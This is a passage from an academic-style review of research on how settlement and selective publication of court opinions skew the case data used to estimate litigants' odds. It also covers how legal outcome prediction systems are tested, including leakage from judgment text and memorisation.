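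|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 60 | 10% | 8% | 82% |
| Went to trial | 123 | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| Dropped the case | 57 | 74% | 5% | 21% |

Juries found the accused guilty as charged more than twice as often in settled cases as in tried ones. Klerman and Lee give the same two percentages in their 2025 review but swap them, giving 82% for tried cases. This must be a slip, because the text and tables of Klerman's original study both show the higher rate in settled cases, and Klerman and Lee later cite that study as an example of a low win rate at trial.

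The dropped cases matter as much as the settled ones for estimating odds. Some modern studies combine the two because courts record both as withdrawals. Doing so here would lower the share guilty as charged among untried cases from 82% to 52%. Most of the gap with tried cases would disappear, because the combined group would contain both the strongest and the weakest prosecutions. The share across all 240 cases was about 45%. A victim who had just started a prosecution and looked only at trials would have underestimated the chance of a full conviction by about eight percentage points, much less than the gap between settled and tried cases suggests.

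All of these figures depend on records with large gaps. Klerman left out 174 of 414 prosecutions because the rolls lacked a verdict, a statement about settlement or both. More than half of the cases known to have settled have no verdict. If all of those defendants were innocent, only 38% of defendants in settled cases were guilty as charged, almost the same as in tried cases. Klerman thinks it implausible that they were all innocent, since clerks recorded innocent verdicts in the dropped cases with great care. He thinks it more likely that judges sometimes didn't ask for a verdict because they were already going to fine the defendant for settling.

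The jurors may also have taken a settlement as a sign of guilt. Klerman replies that this would be rational only if guilty people really were more likely to settle. That is a good defence of the direction of the result but not of its size, because jurors who treated every settlement as a confession would have made a modest difference look large.

People may have settled even though a jury could still hear the case because the policy was new in 1239, judges visited each county only every few years, and even in the 1250s they obtained verdicts in only about 60% of the cases that prosecutors had given up. Klerman checked whether the results changed as people learned about the policy. The share guilty as charged was 87% in settled cases and 44% in tried ones up to 1249, and 73% and 31% after that, so the gap barely changed, from 43 to 42 percentage points.

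As with malpractice, the results fit more than one theory. Defendants probably had more at stake, because those convicted usually paid a fine to the king and none of it went to the prosecutor. They may also have known more, since many were eyewitnesses to the alleged crime and the relatives of a dead victim often were not. The data agreed with nearly every prediction of both theories, so Klerman could not choose between them, which he found somewhat disappointing.

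### Settlement amounts in New York

The confidential New York closing statements include the amount each plaintiff received, but no opinion on who was right. The average settlement was $89,168, and the average judgment was $92,534, counting the 71% of adjudicated cases that plaintiffs lost as zero. The difference would probably be larger if stronger or more valuable claims were much more likely to settle. Helland and colleagues therefore suggested that there may be little or no selection in these cases.

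They also compared the full range of amounts. Nobody knows what the losing plaintiffs would have received if they had won, so the researchers assumed a 29% chance of winning for claims of every size and multiplied each award by that figure. The resulting distribution closely resembles that of settlements. Statistical tests still reject the hypothesis that the two are identical, which the researchers attribute mainly to settlements clustering at round numbers such as $25,000 and $50,000.

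Their model of how this could happen is simple. The two sides agree on the plaintiff's chance of winning, $p$, but make separate errors about the damages, $J$. The plaintiff's estimate is $J(1+\varepsilon_p)$ and the defendant's is $J(1+\varepsilon_d)$. Each side expects a trial to cost it a fraction $\gamma$ of its own estimate. They settle if

$$(p-\gamma)\,J(1+\varepsilon_p) \le (p+\gamma)\,J(1+\varepsilon_d)$$

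Since $J$ appears on both sides, it cancels. A claim for $1 million is then no more likely to go to trial than a claim for $1,000, and the tried cases are a random sample.

Every plaintiff in the model has the same chance of winning, so it cannot show whether strong claims settle more often than weak ones. The New York data cannot show this either, because average payments can match even when the chances of winning differ. Settled claims with a 60% chance of winning $150,000 and tried claims with a 30% chance of winning $300,000 would both be worth $90,000 on average. Helland and colleagues mention other opposite effects that could cancel out. For example, defendants may know more in some cases and plaintiffs in others, or large claims may settle more often while defendants bargain the payments down.

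The comparison also leaves out 38,532 abandoned cases, about 13% of the total. The researchers excluded them because standard models do not predict large numbers of $0 settlements, and because many were probably weak claims that plaintiffs gave up after looking into the facts. Counting them as $0 lowers the average for all cases that ended without a ruling to about $77,000, roughly a sixth below the average judgment. This lower average may be the better comparison for someone who has just hired a lawyer and does not yet know whether her claim will survive investigation.

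An advisor trained on these judgments might give a reasonable estimate of what an average claim is worth. But it would badly mislead a client who took the 29% win rate as her chance of getting any money, because 84% of all cases ended in a settlement. The median settlement was $12,000, whereas the median adjudicated case brought the plaintiff nothing.

Evidence from tax disputes suggests that the size of a claim can matter more than it seems to in New York. Leandra Lederman's *Which Cases Go to Trial?* (1999) compared settled and tried tax court cases and, as Klerman and Lee report, found that disputes over larger sums were more likely to be tried. The basic condition for trial predicts this if legal costs do not rise in proportion to the amount at stake. When a trial costs the two sides $20,000 in total, a disagreement of five percentage points is enough to prevent settlement of a $1 million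 claim but not of a $100,000 one. Lederman could not know who would have won the settled cases, so her study shows that tax judgments over-represent large disputes but not whether they over-represent weak ones.

Linda Stanley and Don Coursey avoided the problem in 1990 by having people bargain over simulated lawsuits in a laboratory. Participants settled more often when trials were more expensive and when their estimates were more precise. These results support the basic account of why people settle, but they do not show which real disputes reach court.

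### Why a 50% win rate proves so little

Most tests of Priest and Klein's theory have used only decided cases, and many consist only of checking whether plaintiffs won half of them. Theodore Eisenberg ran a careful version in 1990 with federal data. If the true win rate were 50% everywhere, the rates in different districts and types of case would scatter around 50% as the results of repeated coin tosses do. They did not, so Eisenberg rejected the hypothesis. Klerman and Lee note that nearly all studies of this kind find a rate other than 50%, but they think such studies cannot settle the question.

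To see why, imagine three courts with 100 disputes each:

| Claims plaintiffs would win | Share of winning claims tried | Share of losing claims tried | Trials | Plaintiff wins at trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 8% | 8 | 4 |
| 80 | 5% | 20% | 8 | 4 |
| 20 | 20% | 5% | 8 | 4 |

All three courts have the same trial rate and the same 50% win rate at trial. There is no selection in the top row. In the middle row, defendants settle most of the claims they would lose, much as in the malpractice study. In the bottom row, mainly the weak claims settle. Someone who sees only the trials cannot tell which court produced them, and an advisor that quoted 50% to new plaintiffs would be right in one court and wrong by 30 points in the other two.

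A win rate far from 50% doesn't disprove Priest and Klein's theory either, because unequal stakes or frequent trials could explain it. To tell whether selection moved the rate closer to 50%, researchers would need to know how the settled cases would have ended at trial.

Klerman's theft cases show how the usual test, which uses only trials, can go wrong. Juries convicted in 56% of the tried cases. Since the accused probably had more at stake, Priest and Klein's model would imply a rate below 50%, and the trials alone would have looked like evidence against it. But the conviction rate in settled theft cases was 75%. Selection had lowered the rate at trial, as the model predicts, but the starting rate was too high for it to fall below 50%.

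### What trial rates add

A better test compares plaintiffs' win rates at different trial rates. If Priest and Klein are right, plaintiffs should win about half of trials where nearly everything settles, and their win rate should vary more where trials are common. *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (Waldfogel, 1993) found this pattern in American federal courts, both across types of case and across individual judges. Plaintiffs won close to half of trials where only about a tenth of cases were tried, but their win rates ranged from very low to very high where trials were common.

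Waldfogel then used the rates to estimate the features of the model. The estimates implied that plaintiffs had more at stake in contract and property cases, that defendants had more at stake in tort cases (claims over injuries and other wrongs), and that tort outcomes were the hardest to predict. They also implied that tried cases were unrepresentative of filed ones. These estimates, like Siegelman and Waldfogel's later ones, depend on the accuracy of Priest and Klein's account of how the parties behave.

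In 1996, Daniel Kessler, Thomas Meites and Geoffrey Miller instead looked at many types of case to see which features were associated with win rates away from 50%. Plaintiffs won 3.8% less often where defendants had more at stake, though the difference was only of borderline statistical significance. Private information, disputes about damages rather than liability, and lawyers whose interests differed from their clients' also helped explain the departures from 50%. The weakness of this method is that researchers seldom know what was at stake in an individual case, so they have to assume, for example, that doctors as a group have more to lose than patients.

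Taiwan is a harder test because most lawsuits there end in a judgment. *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?* (Chang and Hubbard, 2018) uses official records of 476,709 cases, of which 24% settled. Plaintiffs won at least part of what they asked for in about 85% of the rest. Chang and Hubbard grouped the cases by court, procedure and subject, and tested whether groups with more settlements had win rates closer to 50%.

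Chang and Hubbard found that win rates were closer to 50% where settlement rates were higher, but the effect was small. Outside debt collection, where defendants often never respond, a settlement rate ten percentage points higher went with a win rate about one point closer to 50%. In cases worth more than $75,000 there was no clear relationship. They concluded that the evidence favoured Priest and Klein's model over models in which one side has all the private information, though they called it suggestive rather than conclusive. They also found that larger claims were less likely to settle, as in the American tax court.

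Chang and Hubbard's argument against private information seems weaker than their argument for selection. Taiwanese plaintiffs win so often that a rate closer to 50% is usually a lower one. Win rates would also fall if defendants knew more than plaintiffs and settled the claims they expected to lose. Chang and Hubbard answer that, as trials become rare, the better-informed side should win almost all of them, provided that claims range from hopeless to certain. But too few Taiwanese disputes settle for this difference to appear, and a win rate falling from 90% towards 70% fits both explanations.

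Chinese data are more helpful on this point because the win rate starts on the other side of 50 percent. Wei Cui and Zhiyuan Wang studied lawsuits against government agencies in 2017, and Chang and Hubbard report that plaintiffs tended to win fewer than half of them. Plaintiffs won more often where courts decided a smaller share of the cases. If agencies had used better information to settle the claims they would lose, the plaintiffs' win rate should have fallen instead.

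None of these researchers could observe the odds the parties faced when they chose between settlement and trial. Lera and colleagues point out that earlier tests had to infer those odds from trial rates and win rates. Forecasts from predictive models may help to fill this gap in the data.

### Recessions and a falling win rate

In a 1995 study of job discrimination suits in federal courts, Peter Siegelman and John Donohue reasoned that workers who lose their jobs in a recession are more willing to sue over weak claims because they have more trouble finding new jobs. They found that plaintiffs won a smaller share of trials in recessions. If selection hid every change in the quality of cases, that share would have stayed the same.

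According to Klerman and Lee, Siegelman and Donohue's article is the only one that directly tests whether win rates can reveal anything about the underlying cases. The result suggests that selection hides only part of the change in those cases. However, Siegelman and Donohue inferred from economic reasoning that the recession claims were weak, and had no independent reviewers like the doctors who read the malpractice files. Recessions might also change how much employers would pay to settle, which would affect which cases reached trial.

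Weaker lawsuits or a shift in settlements can lower the win rate without any change in the law. *The Curious Incident of the Falling Win Rate* (2019), by Alexandra Lahav and Peter Siegelman, describes a decline in the plaintiff win rate in federal courts. An AI system that gives more weight to recent judgments would lower its odds after such a decline, whatever the cause. But a worker with a strong claim would have a worse chance in court only if the law or the judges had changed.

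### Selection before anyone sues

The comparisons so far begin with people who have already made a claim. In *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis*, Eisenberg and Farber (1996) looked at the earlier choice of whether to sue. They started from evidence that fewer than 10% of people injured by malpractice or faulty products take legal action. Those who do probably find lawsuits less costly or unpleasant than most people would, or actively want their case heard in court.

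Suppose winning a claim would bring $60,000 and suing costs $20,000. A company that cares only about money will sue if its chance of winning is above one third. A person who dreads the stress might act as though suing cost $50,000 and sue only if the chance is above five sixths. Someone who enjoys a fight might act as though it cost $5,000 and sue with any chance above one in 12. If most people who dread lawsuits stay away, the individuals who do sue will tend to have weaker claims than companies do and be more willing to go to trial.

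Eisenberg and Farber tested this on 218,120 federal lawsuits filed between 1986 and 1994, all between parties from different states. They excluded personal injury cases because companies almost never bring them. Individual plaintiffs went to trial in 4.1% of cases and companies in 3.0%. Individuals won 59% of their trials and companies 65%. The difference was much larger among all cases with a recorded winner, where individuals won 61% and companies 84%.

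Part of the gap in trial rates arose because individuals and companies bring different kinds of cases. After adjustment for this, individual plaintiffs were only about 5% more likely than companies to go to trial, a difference of a fraction of a percentage point. It no longer mattered whether the defendant was an individual or a company, which fits the theory, since defendants do not choose to be in court. But Eisenberg and Farber could not measure anyone's attitude to lawsuits, and individuals might also win less often because they have worse lawyers. The overall win rates are even less reliable, because the records list no winner in 74% of the cases that ended without a trial.

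The same data show how much a win rate depends on whether a case reached trial. Among all cases with a recorded winner, plaintiffs won 28% of product liability suits and 99% of foreclosures. At trial, their win rates ranged only from 44% to 69% across case types. Many foreclosure defendants probably never contested the claim, so 99% is a poor estimate of the chance that a homeowner with a serious defence will lose. The trial rate for foreclosures may be a better estimate, but only if her defence resembles those of the few homeowners who went to trial.

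### How far the direct evidence reaches

Nearly all the evidence points to some selection, as Klerman and Lee conclude, with the New York settlements as the main exception. Its effect on the odds is much less certain. Strong claims were less likely than weak ones to reach trial in both the malpractice files and the medieval court rolls, the only sources here with an assessment of the merits of real settled cases. But the defendants in both probably had more at stake than their opponents and may have known more about what had happened. In theory, those conditions leave weak claims for trial, so the agreement between the two studies is weak evidence about other disputes.

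No comparable study covers disputes in which plaintiffs have more at stake than defendants, as Waldfogel's estimates suggest they do in contract and property cases. A developer who raised an advisor's odds for malpractice patients would have direct evidence for the direction of the change but not for its exact size. Raising the odds for contract claims would be a guess, and the correct change might be to lower them.

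## Studies of which court decisions are written and published

Settlement removes most disputes from the public record. Judges decide many of the rest without writing down their reasons, and some written reasons never reach a collection that lawyers or AI systems can search. An AI advisor could therefore learn from a skewed sample even if nobody settled.

### How rarely judges explain a ruling

Trial judges have fairly weak reasons to write opinions. They decide far more disputes than appeal judges do, they often share the work with a jury, and their decisions do not bind other trial courts (Hylton and Kim, *Trial Selection and Estimating Damages Equations*, 2023).

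Hoffman, Izenman and Lidicker (2007), in *Docketology, District Courts, and Doctrine*, counted how often federal trial judges write opinions. They took about 250 cases filed in 2003 from each of four federal trial courts, in Maryland, New York, Pennsylvania and California, and had law students code every order on the dockets. Only 178 of the 5,736 orders, or 3%, came with an opinion. Most of the others were routine, such as orders that scheduled a hearing or approved a settlement. But judges wrote opinions for only 16% of the 1,091 non-routine orders, which the study called "hard". About half of the cases had no hard orders.

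The chance of an opinion depended heavily on the court and the type of ruling. In an otherwise ordinary case in Maryland or California, the chance was about 11% for orders that usually end a case, such as summary judgment, and under 4% for orders about managing the case, such as what evidence the sides must exchange. In the New York court, the chance for a case-ending order was about 42%, with 62% in contract cases and 21% in tort cases. A collection of opinions from that court would therefore over-represent contract rulings by about three to one compared with tort rulings of the same kind.

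Hoffman and colleagues suspect that judges write opinions mainly when they expect an appeal and want to avoid a reversal. Opinions were more common in appealed cases, though an opinion may also encourage the loser to appeal. They found no sign that judges wrote more in types of case usually thought important, such as civil rights. They also describe a survey by Susan Olson, who asked lawyers in Minnesota which of their cases mattered to people other than their client. Only 9% of the cases the lawyers considered important had produced an opinion.

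### Discrimination cases with and without opinions

In *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip*, Siegelman and Donohue (1990) compared cases that had published opinions with cases that did not. They started with all 4,310 job discrimination cases filed in the federal court in Chicago between mid-1972 and the end of 1986. They then ran a very broad search of Lexis, a major commercial database of American law, and matched the docket numbers in the results against their list. They counted a case as published if the search found any opinion from it. Even by this broad definition, only 867 cases (20%) were published.

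Publication also varied by place. In samples from seven federal courts, the share of discrimination cases with an opinion on Lexis ranged from 30% in New York to under 6% in Dallas, Atlanta and New Orleans. Someone who relied on opinions would have underestimated how much of this litigation took place in the South.

For the main comparison, Siegelman and Donohue read the court files of 114 published and 105 unpublished Chicago cases, chosen at random.

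| | Published | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 35% | 68% |
| Certified as a class action | 13% | 2% |
| Alleged age discrimination | 25% | 7% |
| Alleged race discrimination | 48% | 64% |
| Challenged a firing | 62% | 75% |
| Average award per plaintiff | $47,907 | $12,375 |

Published cases also had files more than twice as thick, and their plaintiffs were more often managers, professionals or technical staff. Siegelman and Donohue attribute most of this to complexity and stakes. Complicated cases are harder to predict, so they settle less often, and judges have more to explain when they decide them.

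The effect on win rates is less clear. Plaintiffs won 13% of the published cases that one side won and 3% of the unpublished ones, so the published cases seemed to overstate their chances. But Siegelman and Donohue counted a case that the plaintiff dropped as a win for the defendant, and such cases seldom produce an opinion. Without the dropped cases, plaintiffs won nine of 66 published adjudicated cases (14%) and one of 19 unpublished ones (5%). Weighting the two groups by their share of all filings gives a plaintiff win rate of about 9% among all adjudicated cases, five points below the published figure. A second unpublished win would raise that estimate to about 12%. The difference Siegelman and Donohue reported was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

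The evidence on settlement is much firmer. With the same weights, about 61% of all the cases settled, compared with 35% of the published ones. An advisor trained on the published cases would therefore underestimate a worker's chance of settling, whatever the error in its estimate of her chance of winning in court.

### Gertner's argument about one-sided opinions

Nancy Gertner, who spent 17 years as a federal judge in Massachusetts, thinks written opinions make discrimination claims look weaker than they are. *Losers' Rules* (Gertner, 2012) explains that a judge who grants an employer's motion for summary judgment writes a decision saying why the worker loses, while a judge who refuses it typically writes only "denied" and the case moves on towards trial. Under the federal rule, judges should state their reasons either way, so the imbalance comes from workload and habit. "If you write a decision,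 you have failed," Gertner recalls a senior judge telling colleagues at a training session.

Workers rarely win favourable opinions by filing summary judgment motions themselves. To win one, they have to prove every part of their claim on undisputed facts, and they file only 8% to 9% of these motions in discrimination cases.

The imbalance can be large even if judges treat both sides fairly. Suppose employers file 100 motions and judges grant 70, close to the rate Gertner reports for discrimination cases. If judges write opinions for half of the motions they grant and a tenth of those they deny, the databases will contain 35 opinions against workers and three in their favour. An advisor that counted opinions would put a worker's chance of surviving the motion at 8%, when it is 30%. Its estimate would also leave out the value of surviving, since many cases settle soon after a judge denies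 the motion.

Gertner is at least as concerned about the content of the law. Judges who repeatedly read about facts that did not amount to discrimination may find it hard to imagine facts that do. They also develop shortcuts for disposing of weak claims, and other judges then cite these shortcuts as precedent and apply them to stronger claims. These shortcuts are the "losers' rules" of her title. If she is right, the selection of opinions eventually changes how courts decide cases, and an advisor that gave workers low odds would become more accurate because courts had begun to wrongly reject stronger claims.

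Hoffman and colleagues found that judges wrote less when they denied a motion to dismiss or a motion for summary judgment. Siegelman and Donohue cite two earlier studies with similar results for the decision to publish. This supports Gertner's starting point, although Hoffman and colleagues studied orders from all kinds of civil cases. Across all hard orders, however, they found no link between who won and whether the judge wrote an opinion. Both results can be true if the imbalance is limited to motions that could end the case. They also thought that their coders made the most mistakes in recording who had won, and such mistakes could hide a real link.

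The higher win rate in Siegelman and Donohue's published cases seems to contradict Gertner, but they recorded only how each case ended, so they counted a worker who defeated a motion and then settled as a settlement. Judges granted the defendant summary judgment in 20% of the published cases and 7% of the unpublished ones. Plaintiffs won at trial in 8% of the published cases and 1% of the unpublished ones. Published opinions over-represented both outcomes because both came from cases that the parties fought to the end. Most of the cases in their study also came before the growth in summary judgment that Gertner describes.

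Gertner also reports that employers won in about 86% of published appellate opinions in 1994 and 1995. Without a matching figure for unpublished decisions, this cannot show that publication favours employers, since workers might have lost just as often in those. The evidence gives stronger support to her claim about which rulings judges explain than to any claim about how much published opinions distort the plaintiff win rate.

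### Which appeals reach the databases

Appeal judges usually give some written explanation for their decisions. In the federal courts of appeals, though, about 88% of decisions that resolve an appeal are now "unpublished", which means that they are not binding precedent, as published opinions are. The share differs between courts. *Invisible Adjudication* (Kagan, Gill and Marouf, 2018) notes that one court published fewer than 4% of its decisions in 2015–16.

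Merritt and Brudney (2001), in *Stalking Secret Law*, studied what predicts whether opinions are published in appeals from a government agency's rulings. Judges were more likely to publish when they reversed the agency, which fits the official criteria. But publication also depended on how many judges on the panel had attended elite law schools or were experts in the subject. The unpublished opinions also showed substantial partisan disagreement, so many of those cases were probably not as routine as the rules suggest.

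When judges publish reversals more often than other decisions, the reversal rate among published opinions can be much higher than the true rate. If judges reverse 20 of 100 rulings and publish 60% of the reversals but only 20% of the other decisions, 12 of the 28 published opinions will be reversals. That is a rate of 43%, more than twice the true 20%. Whether this makes plaintiffs look more or less successful depends on who brought the appeals.

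Publication also varies with who the parties are. *Is Unpublished Unequal* (2022), a study of federal appeals from 2008 to 2018, found that people without a lawyer were 12 times less likely to get a published opinion than people with one. Prisoners and immigrants also had low publication rates, while cases the United States had brought as plaintiff had high ones. Some of this gap may exist because the appeals were weaker or simpler. Even so, a collection limited to published opinions contains very few cases like those of the people most likely to ask a free chatbot for legal help.

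"Unpublished" decisions are often easy to find, because Lexis began loading them in the 1980s and Westlaw soon followed. But many decisions are still missing from the databases. *Missing Decisions* (McAlister, 2021) compared the courts' own counts of decided appeals with the contents of Westlaw, Lexis and Bloomberg Law. Of about 34,000 decisions in the year to September 2017, roughly 27% were missing from all three, and in some years the gap was as large as 40%. Many scholars had assumed that the databases held nearly all unpublished decisions.

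The databases miss some decisions because of how courts label them. Courts post documents labeled "opinions" online for free, and the databases collect them from there. A decision labeled a "judgment" may be available only through the federal courts' electronic records system, which charges fees that the database companies do not routinely pay. The missing decisions seem to come disproportionately from appeals by criminal defendants, noncitizens and people without lawyers.

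*Missing Decisions and the United States Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit*, a response to McAlister's article, points out that her estimate relies on summary tables and omits one of the appeals courts. A review in the online law journal Jotwell adds that most of the missing decisions are probably short and give few reasons. So their absence may matter more to someone counting outcomes than to someone looking for legal arguments.

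One important exception is the case of Antonio Jones, a prisoner who alleged that an officer had repeatedly pepper-sprayed him while he sat on the ground in restraints. A trial judge ended his claim against the officer, but the appeals court revived it because a jury could find that the officer had acted maliciously. McAlister could not find the decision in any of the three databases, although it arguably made new law in that court's region. Appeals courts reversed in fewer than 5% of similar prisoners' appeals that year, so someone searching the databases for successful arguments would have missed one of very few examples.

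### Win rates, facts and arguments

A collection of opinions can give the right win rate and still misrepresent the disputes behind it. Siegelman and Donohue explain this in terms of statistical independence. If $Z$ records whether a case has a published opinion and $X$ is some feature of the case, the published cases give a biased average of that feature whenever

$$E(X \mid Z) \neq E(X)$$

The average among published cases can differ from the average among all cases for one feature but not for another. The Chicago opinions over-represented age discrimination and class actions, for example, but their share of female plaintiffs would still have matched the share among all cases if publication was unrelated to a plaintiff's sex.

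Court opinions can mislead someone who uses them to describe what people typically do. Paul Burstein concluded from appellate decisions that women often act collectively against discrimination. Siegelman and Donohue found that, in a national sample of trial-court cases, only 58 of 356 sex discrimination suits (16%) had more than one plaintiff. Collective suits looked common in appellate opinions because they are more likely to reach an appeal.

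An AI advisor can give harmful advice when successful arguments are missing from its database, even if the win rate there is nearly right. Suppose prisoners win five of 100 appeals, and the database lacks 27 of the decisions, including two of the wins. The visible win rate is three in 73, or about 4%, so an advisor that only quotes a rate would be close to the true 5%. But 40% of the successful arguments are missing, so an advisor that searches for similar cases might tell a prisoner with a strong claim that nobody like him has won.

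Gertner's account suggests the same problem for discrimination cases. A system that retrieves summary judgment opinions will return many careful explanations of why evidence was too weak and few of why it was strong enough. Even if the system were given the true rate at which workers survive these motions, it could still be poor at predicting which workers will.

Researchers need the outcomes of cases without opinions to estimate the win rate more accurately, and they can often get these from dockets. To find the missing arguments, they need the text of what the parties or the judge wrote.

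### What legal AI systems train on and search

Court opinions are the easiest legal text to collect in bulk. The Pile, an open collection of training text for language models, was released in 2020 and includes a large set of American opinions gathered by the non-profit Free Law Project. The companies behind Lexis, Westlaw and Bloomberg Law have built prediction or analytics tools alongside their databases. A system limited to opinions misses settlements, unexplained orders and most jury verdicts.

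Even the commercial collections differ from each other. Hoffman and colleagues found 40 opinions on Westlaw that were not on Lexis, nearly all from the California and Maryland courts. In a later comparison, the number of summary judgment opinions in patent cases attributed to one Texas judge ranged from nine to 32 across research products. *Mapping the Iceberg* (Boyd, Kim and Schlanger, 2020) found that the work of federal trial courts looks different depending on whether researchers use published opinions, the commercial databases or the courts' own electronic records.

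Dockets cover far more cases than written opinions do, because they include cases that never produced one. Alexander and colleagues trained their settlement models on docket entries. A docket would show that a judge denied an employer's motion in one word, so counting rulings from dockets could correct the imbalance that Gertner describes. But a docket would not show what evidence persuaded the judge.

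The parties' filings can supply some of that evidence. Lera and colleagues built a system that compares filings, including those from cases that later settled. A complaint describes the dispute before anyone knows how it will end, but it gives only the plaintiff's side and may leave out facts that hurt her case.

Publication rules create other gaps outside the United States. China's Supreme People's Court opened a national website for judgments in 2013, and its 2016 rules required courts to post most of them. The rules excluded divorces, most cases that ended in court mediation and anything else a court considered unsuitable. Courts then posted far fewer judgments each year in the early 2020s. A model trained on the site could therefore treat a change in what courts post as a change in how they decide. German courts publish only a small percentage of their decisions, and higher courts are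 heavily over-represented. In England and Wales, the National Archives has published new judgments since 2022, but county court judges give many decisions orally, and there is often no written version unless someone pays for a transcript.

Even a published judgment omits many facts about the case. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue et al., 2025) tested whether language models change the sentence they propose when a legally irrelevant detail changes. It started from LEEC, a collection of 15,919 Chinese judgments that experts had labelled with details such as the defendant's sex and education. It added other details, such as the defendant's sexual orientation or the length of the trial, because judgments seldom record them. Another collection, CAIL2018, has labels only for the charges, the laws applied and the prison terms. Researchers cannot use such data to check whether an unrecorded fact influenced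 the judge, and a model trained on the data cannot learn that fact's effect directly.

Some litigants have much more complete records than any public collection. Kagan and colleagues found that Westlaw held almost none of the unpublished immigration decisions from some appeals courts, while Lexis held more but still lacked many. According to another Jotwell review, the Justice Department, which represents the government in these appeals, has all of the decisions in its files. It could build an advisor on the complete set, while an immigrant's lawyer would have to rely on the decisions in the databases.

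## Tests of systems that predict legal outcomes

Legal outcome prediction systems use a statistical or language model to estimate how a case will end. Most tests of these systems cannot expose the errors that missing cases cause, because researchers usually score a system on cases from the same collection that it learned from. If employers settled the strong claims, those claims are missing from both the training cases and the test cases, so the system's score does not drop. Many tests also have a simpler fault, which is that the system reads a text the judge wrote after deciding the case.

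### Facts written after the decision

Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 papers from 2014 to August 2023 that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 (7%) clearly used information available before the decision. Most of the others gave a system the "facts" section of a published judgment, sometimes with the court's reasoning, and asked it to name that judgment's outcome. Scores in this literature reach 99%, for a system that classified French cases.

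The facts section reveals the outcome because the judge decides what the facts are. Suppose a worker claims 20 hours of unpaid overtime and her employer replies that she went home on time. If the judge believes her, the judgment may state that she worked 20 extra hours. A system that reads this sentence has read part of the decision, whereas before the hearing there were only two competing accounts. Judges also leave out facts that have no bearing on the legal rule they apply, so even the choice of facts hints at the outcome.

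Medvedeva and McBride describe a 2021 experiment that measured the effect with cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The researchers trained models either on the facts in the final judgments or on statements of facts that the court published soon after receiving the applications. They compared the models by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often a model is right when it predicts an outcome and what share of the cases with that outcome it finds. The best model scored 0.92 with the judgments and 0.64 with the earlier statements.

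Accuracy in the 12 sound studies ranged from 56% to 79%. A system that used the complaints in civil lawsuits to predict rulings on motions was right 61% of the time. The highest figure came from a study of American asylum decisions that also used data on the weather and the news. These percentages are hard to compare because some courts rule the same way so often that a system could score well by always predicting the same outcome.

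Even a sound test may not show how well a system would advise someone who is still deciding whether to apply to the European court. The court publishes its early statements only for some of the applications it accepts, so that person has no such statement to give the system. The system's training data also leaves out the applications that the court turned away. Medvedeva and McBride recommend testing a system on the documents its users would actually have, ideally by recording forecasts for pending cases and then waiting for the courts to decide.

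In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) used a language model to extract facts from 10,306 French appeal decisions about where children should live after their parents separate. Models trained on a single judge's rulings reached F1 scores of up to 93%, compared with 83% for a model trained on many judges. Zambrano took this as evidence that individual judges have their own stable patterns. That may be right, but a model trained on one judge's rulings might also learn how that judge describes the parent who is about to win. Always predicting that the mother would win would have been right in 67% of the rulings.

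### How much the giveaways contribute

The fall from 0.92 to 0.64 in the human rights experiment may exaggerate the problem, because the earlier statements also contained less legitimate information. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the giveaways by removing them from the text. They used 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. For each claim, a system received a brief description, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of about 80 words setting out the facts. A language model instructed to leave out the result had written the summaries from the judgments. The system then predicted a win, a loss or some other outcome.

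Legal experts still found giveaways of the outcome in about a quarter of the 1,128 test claims, and nearly all the trained models did better on those claims than on the rest. To find out why, the researchers examined their best simple model, which based its predictions on 5,000 three-word phrases. They asked DeepSeek, a language model, to identify the phrases that hinted at the outcome, and it picked 200, including "claimant failed to". The researchers then varied what the simple model could use. Each score below is the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes.

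| What the predictor could use | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 0.623 |
| Only the 200 giveaway phrases | 0.561 |
| All phrases in training, no giveaways in the test | 0.609 |
| No giveaways in training | 0.616 |
| Law PhD students reading the same summaries and descriptions | about 0.51 |

Given only the 200 phrases, the model predicted outcomes better than law students who specialised in employment law. This is little evidence of its grasp of employment law, since the phrases hardly describe the disputes. However, retraining the model without the phrases barely reduced its performance. Watson and colleagues conclude that researchers can still learn from judgments if they check the text for leaks.

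DeepSeek's list was unreliable, which weakens the second result. A law professor and a doctoral candidate checked 30 phrases and agreed with each other on 73% of them, but DeepSeek's labels matched the professor's on only 53%. The other 4,800 phrases may therefore include many that give away the outcome, and some of the 200 on the list may be harmless. One listed phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", could be the start of "unauthorised deduction from wages", a type of claim. Deleting phrases also cannot restore facts that the judge left out.

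A leak of this kind affects the information in each case record, and is a separate fault from selection, which affects which cases are in the data. If the researchers had the original claim forms for all 33,158 claims, the hints from the judgments would disappear, but the data would still cover only claims that ended in a written decision. A system could also be trained on every dispute, settled or not, and still use summaries written after each one was over. The tribunal models have both faults. Leaks raise a system's score, so researchers can catch them by repeating the test with earlier documents, but selection may not change the score at all.

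Language models can also recall outcomes instead of predicting them. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, describe how the original GPT-4 solved all ten easy programming puzzles from before its training data ended but none of ten recent ones. A model asked to predict a judgment may similarly have read it, or a news report about it, during training. Tests of language models are therefore most convincing when they use cases decided after the models' training ended.

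### Forecasts made while cases were pending

Lera and colleagues avoided text written after the decision by using the documents that the parties and judges filed during each case. Their 102,721 cases, begun between 1996 and 2022, contain 835,190 filings and orders. At each filing or order, the system made a new forecast of win, loss or settlement.

The researchers followed three rules to keep later information out. They removed the document that recorded the outcome and everything filed on or after its date. They compared each case only with cases that had ended before it began. They trained the system on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the latest 20%, which contained about 143,000 documents.

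The outcome the system rated most likely was correct for 61% of the test documents. Always answering "settlement" would have been correct for 45%. The 45% is higher than the 34% settlement share in the whole sample because the test covers only the most recent cases and counts documents instead of cases. A lawsuit with 50 filings counts 50 times as much as a lawsuit with one, so the 61% is not quite the share of plaintiffs who would get a correct forecast.

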